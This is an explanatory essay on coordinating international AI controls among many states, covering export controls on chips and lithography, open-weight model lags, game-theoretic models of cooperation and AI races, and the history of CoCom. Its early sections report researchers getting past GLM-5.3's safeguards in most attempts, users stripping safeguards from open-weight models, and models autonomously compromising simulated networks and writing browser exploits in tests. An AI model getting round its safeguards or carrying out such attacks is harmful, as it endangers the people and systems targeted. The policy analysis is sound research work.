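# Coordinating AI Controls Among Many Capable States

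## What has to be coordinated, and how many states now matter?

International control of artificial intelligence (AI) means governments acting together to limit who can obtain, build or release AI systems that could do great harm. No treaty yet does this for the most capable systems, but several governments restrict exports of the hardware behind them, and researchers have drafted many proposals for going further. Most of these proposals focus on the United States and China, whose companies build the strongest models, but other countries also have important parts of the technology. A Dutch company makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, a Taiwanese company makes most of the best chips, and a public consortium in Switzerland has trained and released its own language model. A control on any of these works only as long as the states that could supply a substitute comply with it.

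Governments faced the same difficulty earlier with nuclear equipment, missile parts, ingredients for poison gas and military electronics. They responded by forming supplier regimes, groups of states that agree to restrict exports of listed goods or technology while each issues its own licences. Five such regimes, the first dating from 1949, are the closest precedent for AI controls that many states would have to uphold.

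### What a government can control

An AI model is a file of numbers, called parameters or weights. They start out random, and a training run adjusts them over weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. A government can intervene at several points in this process, some of which suit export law much better than others.

Export controls work best on chipmaking machines. The most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon with light, are about the size of a bus, cost well over $100 million, and need the maker's engineers to keep them running. A state that refuses to license one knows roughly what it has stopped. AI chips are harder to track because a few of them fit in a suitcase and distributors abroad can resell them. The countries that controlled goods pass through on the way to a forbidden buyer, called transit states, may make no chips themselves. Customers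 can also rent computing power over the internet, in which case no chip crosses a border and rules about shipments don't cover the transaction unless lawmakers extend them.

Training happens inside a country, so its government can regulate it through domestic law. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a system in which companies would notify the government before any training run above a set amount of computation (10<sup>26</sup> operations was the emerging standard at the time). Regulators might later require a risk assessment or their approval. The amount of computation is a crude proxy for danger, but regulators use it because developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it.

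Once the model exists, the remaining controls are on its weights and on access to it. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can screen customers, watch for misuse and withdraw the model. A developer that releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, permanently gives up those options. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that users can remove the safeguards and run copies on private systems that nobody monitors.

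In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai let only selected security partners use its GLM-5.3 model, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By late September, it had made the weights public. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, then used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They wrote for Anthropic, an American competitor with an interest in contrasting Z.ai's release with its own practice. Anthropic had limited its comparable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to trusted defenders, who used the head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

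### Dangerous capabilities

Hardware matters to these controls mainly because it helps developers build AI systems with dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could cause mass harm, such as giving expert help with biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks autonomously. The ability to carry out cyberattacks is easier to measure than the ability to help with biological weapons, because a tester can build a network and see whether a model breaks into it.

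In late 2026, AISI built a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in, then had OpenAI's models attack it without human help (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and $168 of model usage. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. The result therefore measures what the model can do without safeguards or active defenders. That still matters for a thief who steals the weights, or for anyone once a model this capable has open weights.

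OpenAI rates the model "Critical" for cyber. A model meets OpenAI's definition of that level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws across many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from a high-level goal. AISI's results support the rating. As recently as April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's earlier simulation, which was of a small, weakly defended network.

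### Denial and mutual restraint

Governments can coordinate against such capabilities in two ways. One is denial, in which suppliers keep a technology from outsiders. Casey (2023), in *Export Controls—International Coordination*, a study for the US Congress, finds that the United States has most often used export controls for this purpose, and the supplier regimes work the same way. Their members may keep making and using what they refuse to sell, and several members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, for example, have nuclear weapons.

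Mutual restraint means that states with a technology coordinate to limit their own development or use of it. Most proposed AI treaties aim for this, for instance through a ceiling on training runs. The states under the limit have to consent to it, which the targets of denial never do, and each needs some assurance about what the others are doing in their laboratories and data centres.

The rewards for defection also differ. A state defects when it breaks an agreed control, openly or secretly, while others keep it. Under denial, the defector usually gains a sale, and the classic form is backfilling, or selling to a customer another supplier has refused. Under mutual restraint, the defector may gain the capability itself before those who kept the rule. Under both, a state can free-ride by enjoying the security that others' controls provide without sharing the burden.

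Restraint and denial can support each other. Belfield proposes an international agency to check that states regulate advanced AI at home, together with a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which only states that pass the check could import the best chips. Denial would then be the penalty that enforces restraint. The record of the supplier regimes is directly relevant to the chip agreement, but much less useful for judging whether the United States or China would accept inspectors in its data centres.

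### Which states matter at each layer

A capable jurisdiction is a state whose firms or laboratories could supply, build or release something a control is meant to restrict. Which states qualify depends on the control. The Netherlands, for example, is indispensable to a ban on advanced lithography exports but marginal to a cap on training runs. The term is "jurisdiction" because legal authority over the firm is what matters, and more than one state may have it.

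| Layer | Leading states | Others with a part | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most advanced lithography | 1: Netherlands | Germany and the United States, which supply key components | end of 2025 |
| Other chipmaking equipment | 3: United States, Japan, Netherlands | China, South Korea | end of 2025 |
| Leading-edge chip fabrication | 3: Taiwan, South Korea, United States | China, behind the leaders; Japan, building a first plant | end of 2025 |
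| AI chip design | 1: United States | China | end of 2025 |
| Large-scale computing power | 1: United States | China, with about a tenth; many others share the rest | November 2026 |
| Frontier models | 1: United States | United Kingdom, home of Google DeepMind | December 2026 |
| Open-weight models close behind | 2: China, United States | | December 2026 |
| National models further back | Switzerland, France, South Korea, United Arab Emirates and more | | 2025–2026 |

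States' positions in hardware usually take years to shift, so the entries for the end of 2025 are probably still close to right. The entries on Chinese and Japanese progress in chip fabrication are the most likely to be out of date.

Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the extreme ultraviolet light machines needed to make the most advanced chips. Its mirrors come from Zeiss in Germany and much of its light source from a plant in California. The American components give Washington a basis for claiming extraterritorial control over the machines, which means applying a national rule to firms or goods in other countries. Belfield compares the AI supply chain with the nuclear trade. Each dual-use item (one with both civilian and military uses) on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three.

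That comparison is the best argument that AI hardware is easier to control than nuclear goods were, though it sets a count of companies at one point in time against nuclear figures that had decades to grow. It also assumes, as Belfield openly states, that progress will continue to depend on ever larger amounts of computing. Better algorithms, or training spread across many smaller sites, would weaken the argument.

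Computing power is concentrated in both ownership and location. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has been located in the United States and about 10% in China. The remaining 18% or so matters disproportionately if the concern is that customers who cannot buy chips at home will rent them elsewhere.

American companies also lead in frontier models. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had the top scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon was three points behind. Google's AI division has its headquarters in London, which gives Britain some legal leverage over one of the three leading developers.

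Below that level the field widens quickly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists the ten best models on another index at the start of September, of which the top four were closed and the next four open. It also describes the Swiss project, which trained its model on public supercomputers and released the weights, training code and data. Mozilla campaigns for open software and is not a neutral source, but the Swiss case shows that a small, rich state can train a model without a technology giant. It does not make Switzerland a supplier of dangerous capabilities. A control on all language models would have to include Switzerland, but one on models that can break into hardened networks could leave it out for now.

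The number of states that must agree depends on the layer a control targets. One government can stop sales of extreme ultraviolet machines, and three governments could control most other chipmaking equipment. Controls on open-weight models somewhat behind the frontier require both the United States and China, and the number of other states needed grows as the controls cover less capable models.

### How quickly capability spreads

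Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones give a rough idea of how long any limit on access can hold. They measure two lags that are easy to confuse. The lag at release is the time between a closed model first reaching a level of performance and the release of open weights that match it. The lag today is the time since a closed model first performed as well as the best current open model, so it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

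Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates how long after closed models the best open-weight model and the best American one reached the same scores. He takes scores from an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale, then counts back to the day a publicly available closed model first matched the open model's score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier (about three months). The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier (about six months). The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

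Measured at release, Kimi's lag was only 64 days and Ergo's was 175. Lags for older releases in Raschka's data range from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to 130 for DeepSeek-R1, so it is hard to see a steady trend. Other measures of general ability give similar results. Epoch AI estimates an average gap of four months since January 2026, and Mozilla estimates about 4.4 months from data on how long a task models can complete.

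In cyber the gap looks somewhat longer. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, Barry used a version of the group's index restricted to cybersecurity tests. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, above GPT-5.4 from March (157) and just below GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview from April (162 and 165). That put it six to seven months behind as of October. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

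In July 2026, AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. It tested models on 70 short cyber tasks and on simulated networks. GLM-5.2, released in June, roughly matched the best closed models from February on the short tasks and one from the previous November on the networks. AISI measures the time between model releases, while Epoch counts back from the date of writing, so Epoch's higher figure doesn't show that the gap has widened since July.

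These figures understate the lead of the American companies because they cover only published models. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months and very likely have far better models in house. This hidden lead is the relevant measure for controls on a race between governments, but the public figures are more useful for controls on misuse by criminals or small states, because they track what anyone can download.

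A downloaded model is also cheap to run. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus models of the time, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro was also the weakest attacker. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 studied security fixes that had not yet reached users and produced working attacks on six versions of Firefox for roughly $1,000 each. Chip controls can slow the training of the next model but do little about the use of one already in circulation, particularly since, according to research listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year.

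### The five supplier regimes

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, was the Western bloc's Cold War body for restricting trade with communist states. The other four regimes still operate. The dates and membership figures below come mainly from Casey and from *Multilateral instruments and standards for dual-use export controls*, a teaching text on non-proliferation.

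| Regime | Years | Members | Subject | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom | 1949–1994 | 17 at its end: most of NATO, Japan and Australia | Strategic goods bound for communist states | Unanimity |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | since 1974 | 48 | Nuclear material, equipment and related dual-use goods | Consensus |
| Australia Group | since 1985 | 42 states and the European Union | Chemical and biological weapons materials and equipment | Consensus |
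| Missile Technology Control Regime | since 1987 | 35 | Missiles, drones and their components | Consensus |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | since 1996 | 42 | Conventional arms and related dual-use goods | Consensus |

Members of each of the four current regimes agree on a list of goods, and each government then writes the list into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions. None of the regimes is a treaty or legally binding. Decisions require consensus, so any member can block one. This slows agreement, but members are more likely to carry out a decision they have all accepted. Some regimes also have a no-undercut rule, under which members promise not to approve a sale that another member has refused, or at least not without consulting that member. A state can also apply a regime's rules without being a member, as an adherent. Three states have declared themselves adherents to the missile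 regime and one to the Australia Group.

Lists always leave gaps, since an exporter can sell a machine that falls just short of the listed performance. The regimes therefore also include catch-all controls, which require a licence for unlisted goods when the exporter knows or suspects a forbidden use. These controls depend on good intelligence and on exporters who ask questions. They are especially hard to apply to emerging technologies, where members often disagree about the danger and there is no settled technical standard on which to base a list entry. Members may need years to agree on an entry, while the best open-weight models have lately trailed the closed frontier by three to seven months.

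## Does adding more states make cooperation harder in theory?

The four supplier regimes that still operate have between 35 and 48 members, while most theory about cooperation between rivals starts with two. Adding members can make cooperation easier in some ways and harder in others. In the simplest model, an embargo gets easier to keep as more suppliers join. The difficulties come from factors that model leaves out, such as members who care less than the rest, violations that nobody notices and punishments that nobody wants to carry out.

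### Two rivals

The usual starting point is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use it to set out the view, which they reject, that a great power should race to build artificial general intelligence (AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain). If both powers hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing yields more whether the rival holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 0), so both race and end up with 2. Only the order of these payoffs matters, not their size.

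If the powers play only once, both will race. If they play every year, a power that races this year can expect its rival to race next year, so it has to weigh the immediate gain against that loss. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, calls this the shadow of the future. Its strength depends on the discount factor, *d*, the value a player puts on next year's payoff relative to this year's. At *d* = 0.9, a payoff a year away counts for 90% of what the same payoff would count for today. If both powers hold back forever, each gets a total worth 3/(1 − *d*). A power that races gets 4 this year and 2 every year afterwards. The two options are worth the same at *d* = 0.5, so a player with a higher *d* will cooperate, provided that its rival does the same.

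The argument fails if everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody can punish a defection in the final round, so states will defect then, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Oye thinks this matters little between governments, because they rarely know when their dealings will end.

### From two suppliers to many

A similar calculation works for denial. Suppose *n* suppliers agree to keep an item from a buyer. Selling to the buyer would bring in a total profit of *M* a year, and each supplier gains security worth *B* a year while denial holds. A supplier that breaks the agreement has the market to itself for one year and earns *M*, but loses the security. The other suppliers start selling in the second year, and from then on each of the *n* suppliers earns *M*/*n* a year.

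Keeping the agreement is worth *B*/(1 − *d*) in total. Breaking it is worth *M* plus (*M*/*n*) × *d*/(1 − *d*). Multiplying both by (1 − *d*) shows that restraint pays if

*B* ≥ *M*[(1 − *d*) + *d*/*n*]

At *d* = 0.9, this gives the following thresholds.

| Suppliers | Security each needs per year | Total across the group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.55*M* | 1.1*M* |
| 5 | 0.28*M* | 1.4*M* |
| 10 | 0.19*M* | 1.9*M* |
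| 17 | 0.15*M* | 2.6*M* |
| 42 | 0.12*M* | 5.1*M* |

So adding states need not by itself make cooperation harder. The defector's one good year is worth the same in a group of any size, but in a larger group it then shares the market with more competitors and earns less. A price war would push each seller's earnings below *M*/*n* and make restraint easier still. If the defector could keep its early customers, it would earn more than *M*/*n*, and restraint would be harder.

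The per-member figure falls with size only because each supplier gets all of *B*. That assumption is reasonable for security against a weapon, since one state's safety doesn't use up another's. But the combined gain that members need rises with size, which matters once they differ in how much they value that security.

### Unequal stakes

Each member weighs its own security against its own share of the market, so whether the agreement holds depends on the least threatened member. With ten suppliers, each must value denial at 0.19*M* a year or more to comply. A member that values it at only 0.05*M* will defect unless the others make up the 0.14*M* difference every year, in money or in something else it wants.

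Suppose each of the other nine members values denial at 0.25*M*. Each could then pay up to 0.06*M* before it would rather defect. Together they could pay 0.54*M*, which easily covers the 0.14*M* needed to keep one indifferent member in the agreement. With three indifferent members, the other seven could pay 0.42*M*, exactly the amount needed. With four, the other six could pay only 0.36*M* of the 0.56*M* needed, so the agreement fails. Payments also give every member a reason to pretend that it cares less about denial than it does.

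Oye gives three reasons why cooperation is harder among more states. First, a larger group is more likely to include a state that discounts the future heavily, or is too weak at home to carry out a policy of answering defection with defection. Second, it is harder to find a common interest and negotiate over it. During the Cuban missile crisis, two governments had to reach an understanding, whereas in 1914 it was hard even to work out which governments mattered and what each wanted. The third reason concerns punishment.

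### Detection

The threshold of 0.19*M* assumes that the others always notice a forbidden sale. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2026) proves an exact condition for when they notice it only with some probability and respond by defecting for good. For each player, the gain from one year of defection, multiplied by (1 − *d*), must not exceed the yearly loss from the collapse of cooperation, multiplied by *d* and by the probability of detection.

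In the ten-supplier example, a 50% chance of detection raises the threshold from 0.19*M* to 0.26*M*. If the others catch only one defection in ten, the threshold is 0.57*M*, slightly higher than for two suppliers who each see everything the other does. Adding suppliers therefore helps only if they can still watch each other, and with more sellers it is harder to tell which one sold an item that turned up in the wrong place. Dasdan's condition also assumes no false alarms. With forty-odd members and imperfect intelligence there would be some, and a rule of permanent retaliation would then end the agreement by mistake.

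Faster detection and response also help. If the ten suppliers notice and respond within three months rather than a year, the threshold falls to about 0.12*M*, because the defector has the market to itself for a shorter time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies this idea to two countries that limit AI development. A country that is behind has a limited window to respond to a secret advance, which in the model equals the time it needs to catch up minus the delay in putting its response into effect. Monitoring has to detect the advance within that window.

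### Punishment

Retaliation hurts only the offender in a two-player game, but in a larger group it usually hurts everyone. Oye imagines twenty prisoners, any one of whom can get all the others convicted by confessing. Answering one confession with another punishes the eighteen prisoners who kept silent, and may cause cooperation to collapse throughout the group.

Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups provide too little of any good their members share. Each member bears the full burden of its own contribution but receives only a small part of the benefit, so it prefers to free-ride. This seems to conflict with the "folk theorems" of repeated game theory, which show that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation in a group of any size. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, reconciles the two by also requiring that,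 when the time comes to punish a defector, the members prefer doing so to letting the offence go.

Suppose restraint costs a country 2.5, and each country that exercises restraint gives every country in the group, itself included, a benefit of 1. If three countries cooperate, each nets 0.5. If one leaves, the other two would net −0.5 by carrying on, so they stop, and the country that left gets nothing. An agreement among three therefore holds, because each country does better by staying. If four countries cooperate, each nets 1.5. If one leaves, the other three still net 0.5 each by carrying on, so they do, and the country that left nets 3. An agreement among four therefore fails, because everyone can foresee that the remaining countries wouldn't carry out a threat to disband.

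The largest number of countries that can cooperate thus depends on the problem. Barrett finds that three can be too many in some cases and that 200 can count as a "small" number in others. But 200 can cooperate only when cooperation gains the world little. Governments can make cooperation more likely by changing the payoffs. Barrett's example is the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which restricts trade with non-members and which nearly every country has joined. The model assumes that all countries are alike, which Barrett acknowledges is false.

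Denial by suppliers differs from this in a way that initially helps cooperation. If one supplier can fully replace the others, a single defection ends the embargo's security benefit for everyone, so the rest have no reason to keep refusing sales. Their threat to start selling is therefore believable, but their threat to keep selling is much less so, because all of them, including the defector, would rather restore the embargo. A supplier that expects to be forgiven has less to fear from defecting. In the ten-supplier example, the threshold is 0.19*M* if the embargo collapses permanently, 0.29*M* if the others take the defector back after five years, and 0.57*M* if they do so after one year.

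### Leaks

So far we have assumed that a state that wants to comply always manages to. In practice, an official may misjudge a licence, a distributor may lie about where a shipment is going, or a thief may copy a model's weights. If each member independently has, for illustration, a 5% chance of leaking in a given year, the chance that none leaks is 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>, where *n* is the number of members.

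| Members | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.75% |
| 5 | 22.6% |
| 17 (CoCom at its end) | 58.2% |
| 42 (Wassenaar today) | 88.4% |

For 42 members to face roughly the same risk as two, each would have to cut its own rate twentyfold, to about 0.25% a year.

The assumption that leaks are independent is doubtful, and leak-free years could be either more or less common than it implies. A rise in the black-market price tempts smugglers everywhere in the same year, so leaks would cluster and more years would have none. But a buyer who finds one route closed will try the next, so a leak prevented in one country reappears in another and fewer years have none. If 42 members each leak 5% of the time, the chance of at least one leak could in principle be anything from 5%, if they always leaked together, to 100%. Leak rates would also differ between members. A determined buyer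 looks for the weakest member, so the quality of the worst licensing office probably matters more than the number of members.

Admitting a capable state to a regime may lower the total risk, although the table could be read to imply the opposite. Joining doesn't cause the state to start leaking, and outside the regime it may sell quite openly. The relevant number is the total number of capable jurisdictions, including those outside the regime.

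A leak also matters more for some items than for others. A buyer who smuggles in a few hundred chips gains only those chips, but a thief who steals one copy of a model's weights can run the model on as many machines as they have available.

### When every state is needed, and when a few will do

Some shared goods exist only if every relevant state contributes. Denying a buyer a product works this way when each supplier's product is a full substitute for the others'. So does keeping a dangerous method secret, because a single publication ends the secrecy. Oye's twenty prisoners face the same problem, since only one has to confess. In these cases the least willing member determines how much of the good everyone gets, and the calculations about weak members and leaks apply fully.

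A few states, or even one, can provide other goods for all. When a company or government finds a flaw in widely used software and the maker repairs it, every user benefits, including those in countries that did nothing. Free-riding is irritating in such cases but doesn't stop the good from being provided. Olson thought that small groups do better partly because one member may gain enough from the good to provide it alone.

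Other goods fall between these, and each contribution adds something to them. If several developers each run a risk of causing a disaster, one developer taking more care lowers the total risk even if the others change nothing. Barrett's model describes goods of this kind. When one state defects, the others keep cooperating because it is still in their interest, so the defector goes unpunished.

AI controls fall into all of these categories, depending on what they restrict. Controls on the most advanced lithography machines need only the Netherlands. Controls on AI chips are a mixture, because buyers can turn to China's own chips, but those are an imperfect substitute. A ban on releasing dangerous open-weight models needs the cooperation of every state whose developers could build one, since a single release defeats it.

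### Relative gains

Governments may care less about what they gain from an agreement than about whether a rival gains more. Political scientists call this a concern for relative gains, and in the 1980s and 1990s they debated how much it hinders cooperation. If two states care only about relative gains, they cannot cooperate, because any gain one makes on the other is the other's loss.

In theory, fears about relative gains should hinder cooperation less among many capable states than between two. Suppose a state judges any deal by its own gain minus the average gain of all other states. With two states, a deal that gives it 1 and its partner 2 is worth 1 − 2 = −1, so it refuses. With ten, the same deal is worth 1 − 2/9, or about 0.78, because the eight states outside the deal gain nothing. Refusing would also leave it behind if its partner then made the deal with another state.

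The argument that adding states weakens concern about relative gains is a reason to be less pessimistic about large numbers, but it has limited application to AI. It assumes that each state compares itself with all the others. If American officials compare the United States only with China, and Chinese officials do the reverse, adding forty other states does not reduce either side's concern. The argument applies least where a few states dominate, as they do at the frontier of AI. It is more likely to hold among second-tier suppliers, which have many competitors and no single rival. *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* also treats the concern as variable, and its model ties the concern to the constraints a state faces rather than to a fixed preference.

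### What happens in a race

Cooperation in a repeated game depends on the players expecting further rounds. A state that believes the first to build AGI will permanently dominate the others expects no further rounds, so the prospect of future rewards or retaliation gives it no reason to cooperate. Researchers model this situation as a race for a prize.

Some of them doubt that racing is in anyone's interest even then. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that proponents leave out the risks of the race itself, including preventive war and loss of control over the AI. They add that a power can influence whether its rival races. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds conditions under which a moratorium serves a superpower's own interest. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) considers two firms that scale up their models until the growing danger outweighs the gain, and gives a formula for their stopping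 point. All of these analyses concern two players, or at most a few great powers.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an AI race in which the number of teams can vary. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The project then succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise ends in disaster for everyone. Success is worth 1 to the winner. To a loser it is worth 1 minus the enmity between the teams, so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Cutting safety can win the race when µ is small but helps little when µ is large, because capability then decides the outcome.

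The effect of numbers depends on what the teams know. The figures below come from putting an enmity of 0.5 into the paper's formulas.

| What each team knows | µ = 1, 2 teams | µ = 1, 5 teams | µ = 6, 2 teams | µ = 6, 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 8.1% | 18.7% |

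Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster, and raises it by a lot when winning depends mostly on cutting corners. The exception is a race in which winning depends mostly on skill and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader takes risks if the runner-up is close behind, which is more likely with more teams.

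The exception rests on strong assumptions. Only the winner can cause a disaster, the team with the highest score always wins, and no team can leave the race or sign an agreement. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes two of these assumptions, but only for a race between two states. In its model, luck plays a part, so a small lead improves a state's chances without guaranteeing victory. The race is then safer when the states know each other's capabilities than when they keep them private, unless small leads are nearly decisive.

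They also let the loser's carelessness contribute to the risk, as it would if both states ran dangerous tests during the race. Each state then relies on the other's caution and invests less in its own safety. When the winner's and loser's carelessness contribute equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its own capability, safety falls to 55% of what it would be if only the winner's carelessness mattered. The Armstrong model's exception is therefore probably no longer reassuring, because a weak, reckless team that loses the race can still do damage, and with many states there would be more such teams.

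Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the most helpful way to change the number of teams is to encourage them to merge. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) consider the fullest version of that idea, an international monopoly on the most advanced AI. Their article compares forms of governance and contains no race model. They think a monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring than a treaty among several developers, but that states might lose some of their sovereignty.

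*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the number of competitors affects a race to build AGI, though the competitors are companies rather than states. In the model, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect building AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in a summary from UChicago Harris (2026) that a disaster would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. The same reasoning would apply to a middle power that cannot stop the leaders.

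*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives illustrative numbers for the effect. It models the period in which AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human experts everywhere. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. The probability of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. A common rule on research spending would lower the probability for three labs to 6% by extending development from 18 months to 69.

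In Gan's model, adding labs makes each one less willing to delay, for two reasons. Each lab counts only its own share of the danger it creates, and that share shrinks as the number of labs grows. Each new lab is also another rival from which to win the prize. For a lab to accept a month's delay, the delay must reduce accumulated hazard by 5.0% a month with two labs, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.25% is enough.

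The specific numbers are less reliable than the pattern. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and tuned the model so that three labs would reproduce it. The model assumes that each added lab brings its own computing power and that the total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, the pressure to race peaks at three labs, and each lab may spend less on research as more join. Total risk still rose with every lab added, up to the five that Gan calculated.

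In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Early choices, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind explained unsafe play better than willingness to take risks did. Each race had only two players, so the experiment can't show whether this fear grows with more rivals.

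The number of players may matter most for what one careful player can achieve alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm can sometimes make its rivals slow down by credibly committing to slow down itself. In Gan's model, the rivals' response to a small step of this kind depends on the number of labs, *N*. They slow down only if the prize for winning is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what a lab keeps whether it wins or loses. If the prize is worth less than that, they speed up. The multiple is zero with two labs, so the rival always slows down, but it rises to 3 with three labs, 8 with four and 80 with ten.

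## How did CoCom keep its members in line, and why did they defect?

CoCom, the Cold War embargo committee, is a long case study of suppliers with unequal stakes. The United States usually wanted the widest embargo, while its allies tended to put trade first. CoCom had no treaty and could not punish members, yet it lasted 45 years. Members mostly followed its rules, but they often got permission for exceptions and sometimes broke the rules.

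### The committee in Paris

The United States, Britain and France agreed on the general direction of a joint embargo, then approached other European governments in secret. Several of those governments doubted that the embargo was legal. CoCom began work on 1 January 1950 with the three founders plus Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined within months, Portugal in 1952, and Japan, Greece and Turkey in 1953. Spain joined in 1985 and Australia in 1989, bringing the total to 17.

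The Office of Technology Assessment doubted that CoCom's founders ever wrote their agreement down (*Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 study for the US Congress). Members had no legal duty to attend or to follow decisions. European governments did not want to be seen discriminating against Soviet trade, according to *Cold War Lessons for Export Controls Against China* (2025), a Texas National Security Review interview with two scholars of the committee. West German officials told the Office that CoCom would probably collapse if it became a formal organisation, because other members, notably France, would refuse to acknowledge it in public. In May 1957 a British minister refused an MP's request for a public guide to the controls because the procedures were confidential (Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, 1957).

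Members kept three lists, covering munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods. They argued mostly about the industrial list, which covered dual-use items such as computers and jet engines. That list had three parts. Members agreed not to sell items in the first without the committee's permission. They could sell items in the second up to a set quantity. They could sell items in the third freely if they monitored how the buyer used them and reported the sale.

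Every CoCom decision had to be unanimous, which gave each member two vetoes. A member could keep an item off the control list, and it could block another member's request to sell a listed item. Today's supplier regimes have kept only the first veto. The United States used the veto over sales most often, according to Marks (2023) in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*.

A government could still go ahead after a refusal by claiming a national interest. A State Department official told the Office of Technology Assessment that this had happened about 12 times in 30 years. More often, governments kept awkward cases away from the committee. When Britain first proposed selling Harrier jets to China, for instance, it dealt with the other governments directly.

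*The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes a CoCom secretariat of about a dozen people with a budget of roughly $500,000 a year. Before 1976, CoCom had no computer system, research staff or military advisers. Each member investigated and prosecuted its own exporters.

### Why members stayed

American aid held the committee together at first. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's total trade with Eastern Europe was about $1.8 billion. Under the Battle Act of 1951, a country that shipped embargoed goods to communist states would lose its aid unless the president found that cutting it off would harm American security. No president ever cut off aid under the Act. The United States agreed to exceptions in CoCom, which gave the president grounds for continuing the aid.

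In the supplier model, aid was a payment to members that valued denial less than the United States did. Aid shrank quickly, and by 1955 it was $2.0 billion, less than Western Europe's $2.5 billion in trade with the East. CoCom lasted almost forty more years, so aid alone cannot explain how it kept its members in line.

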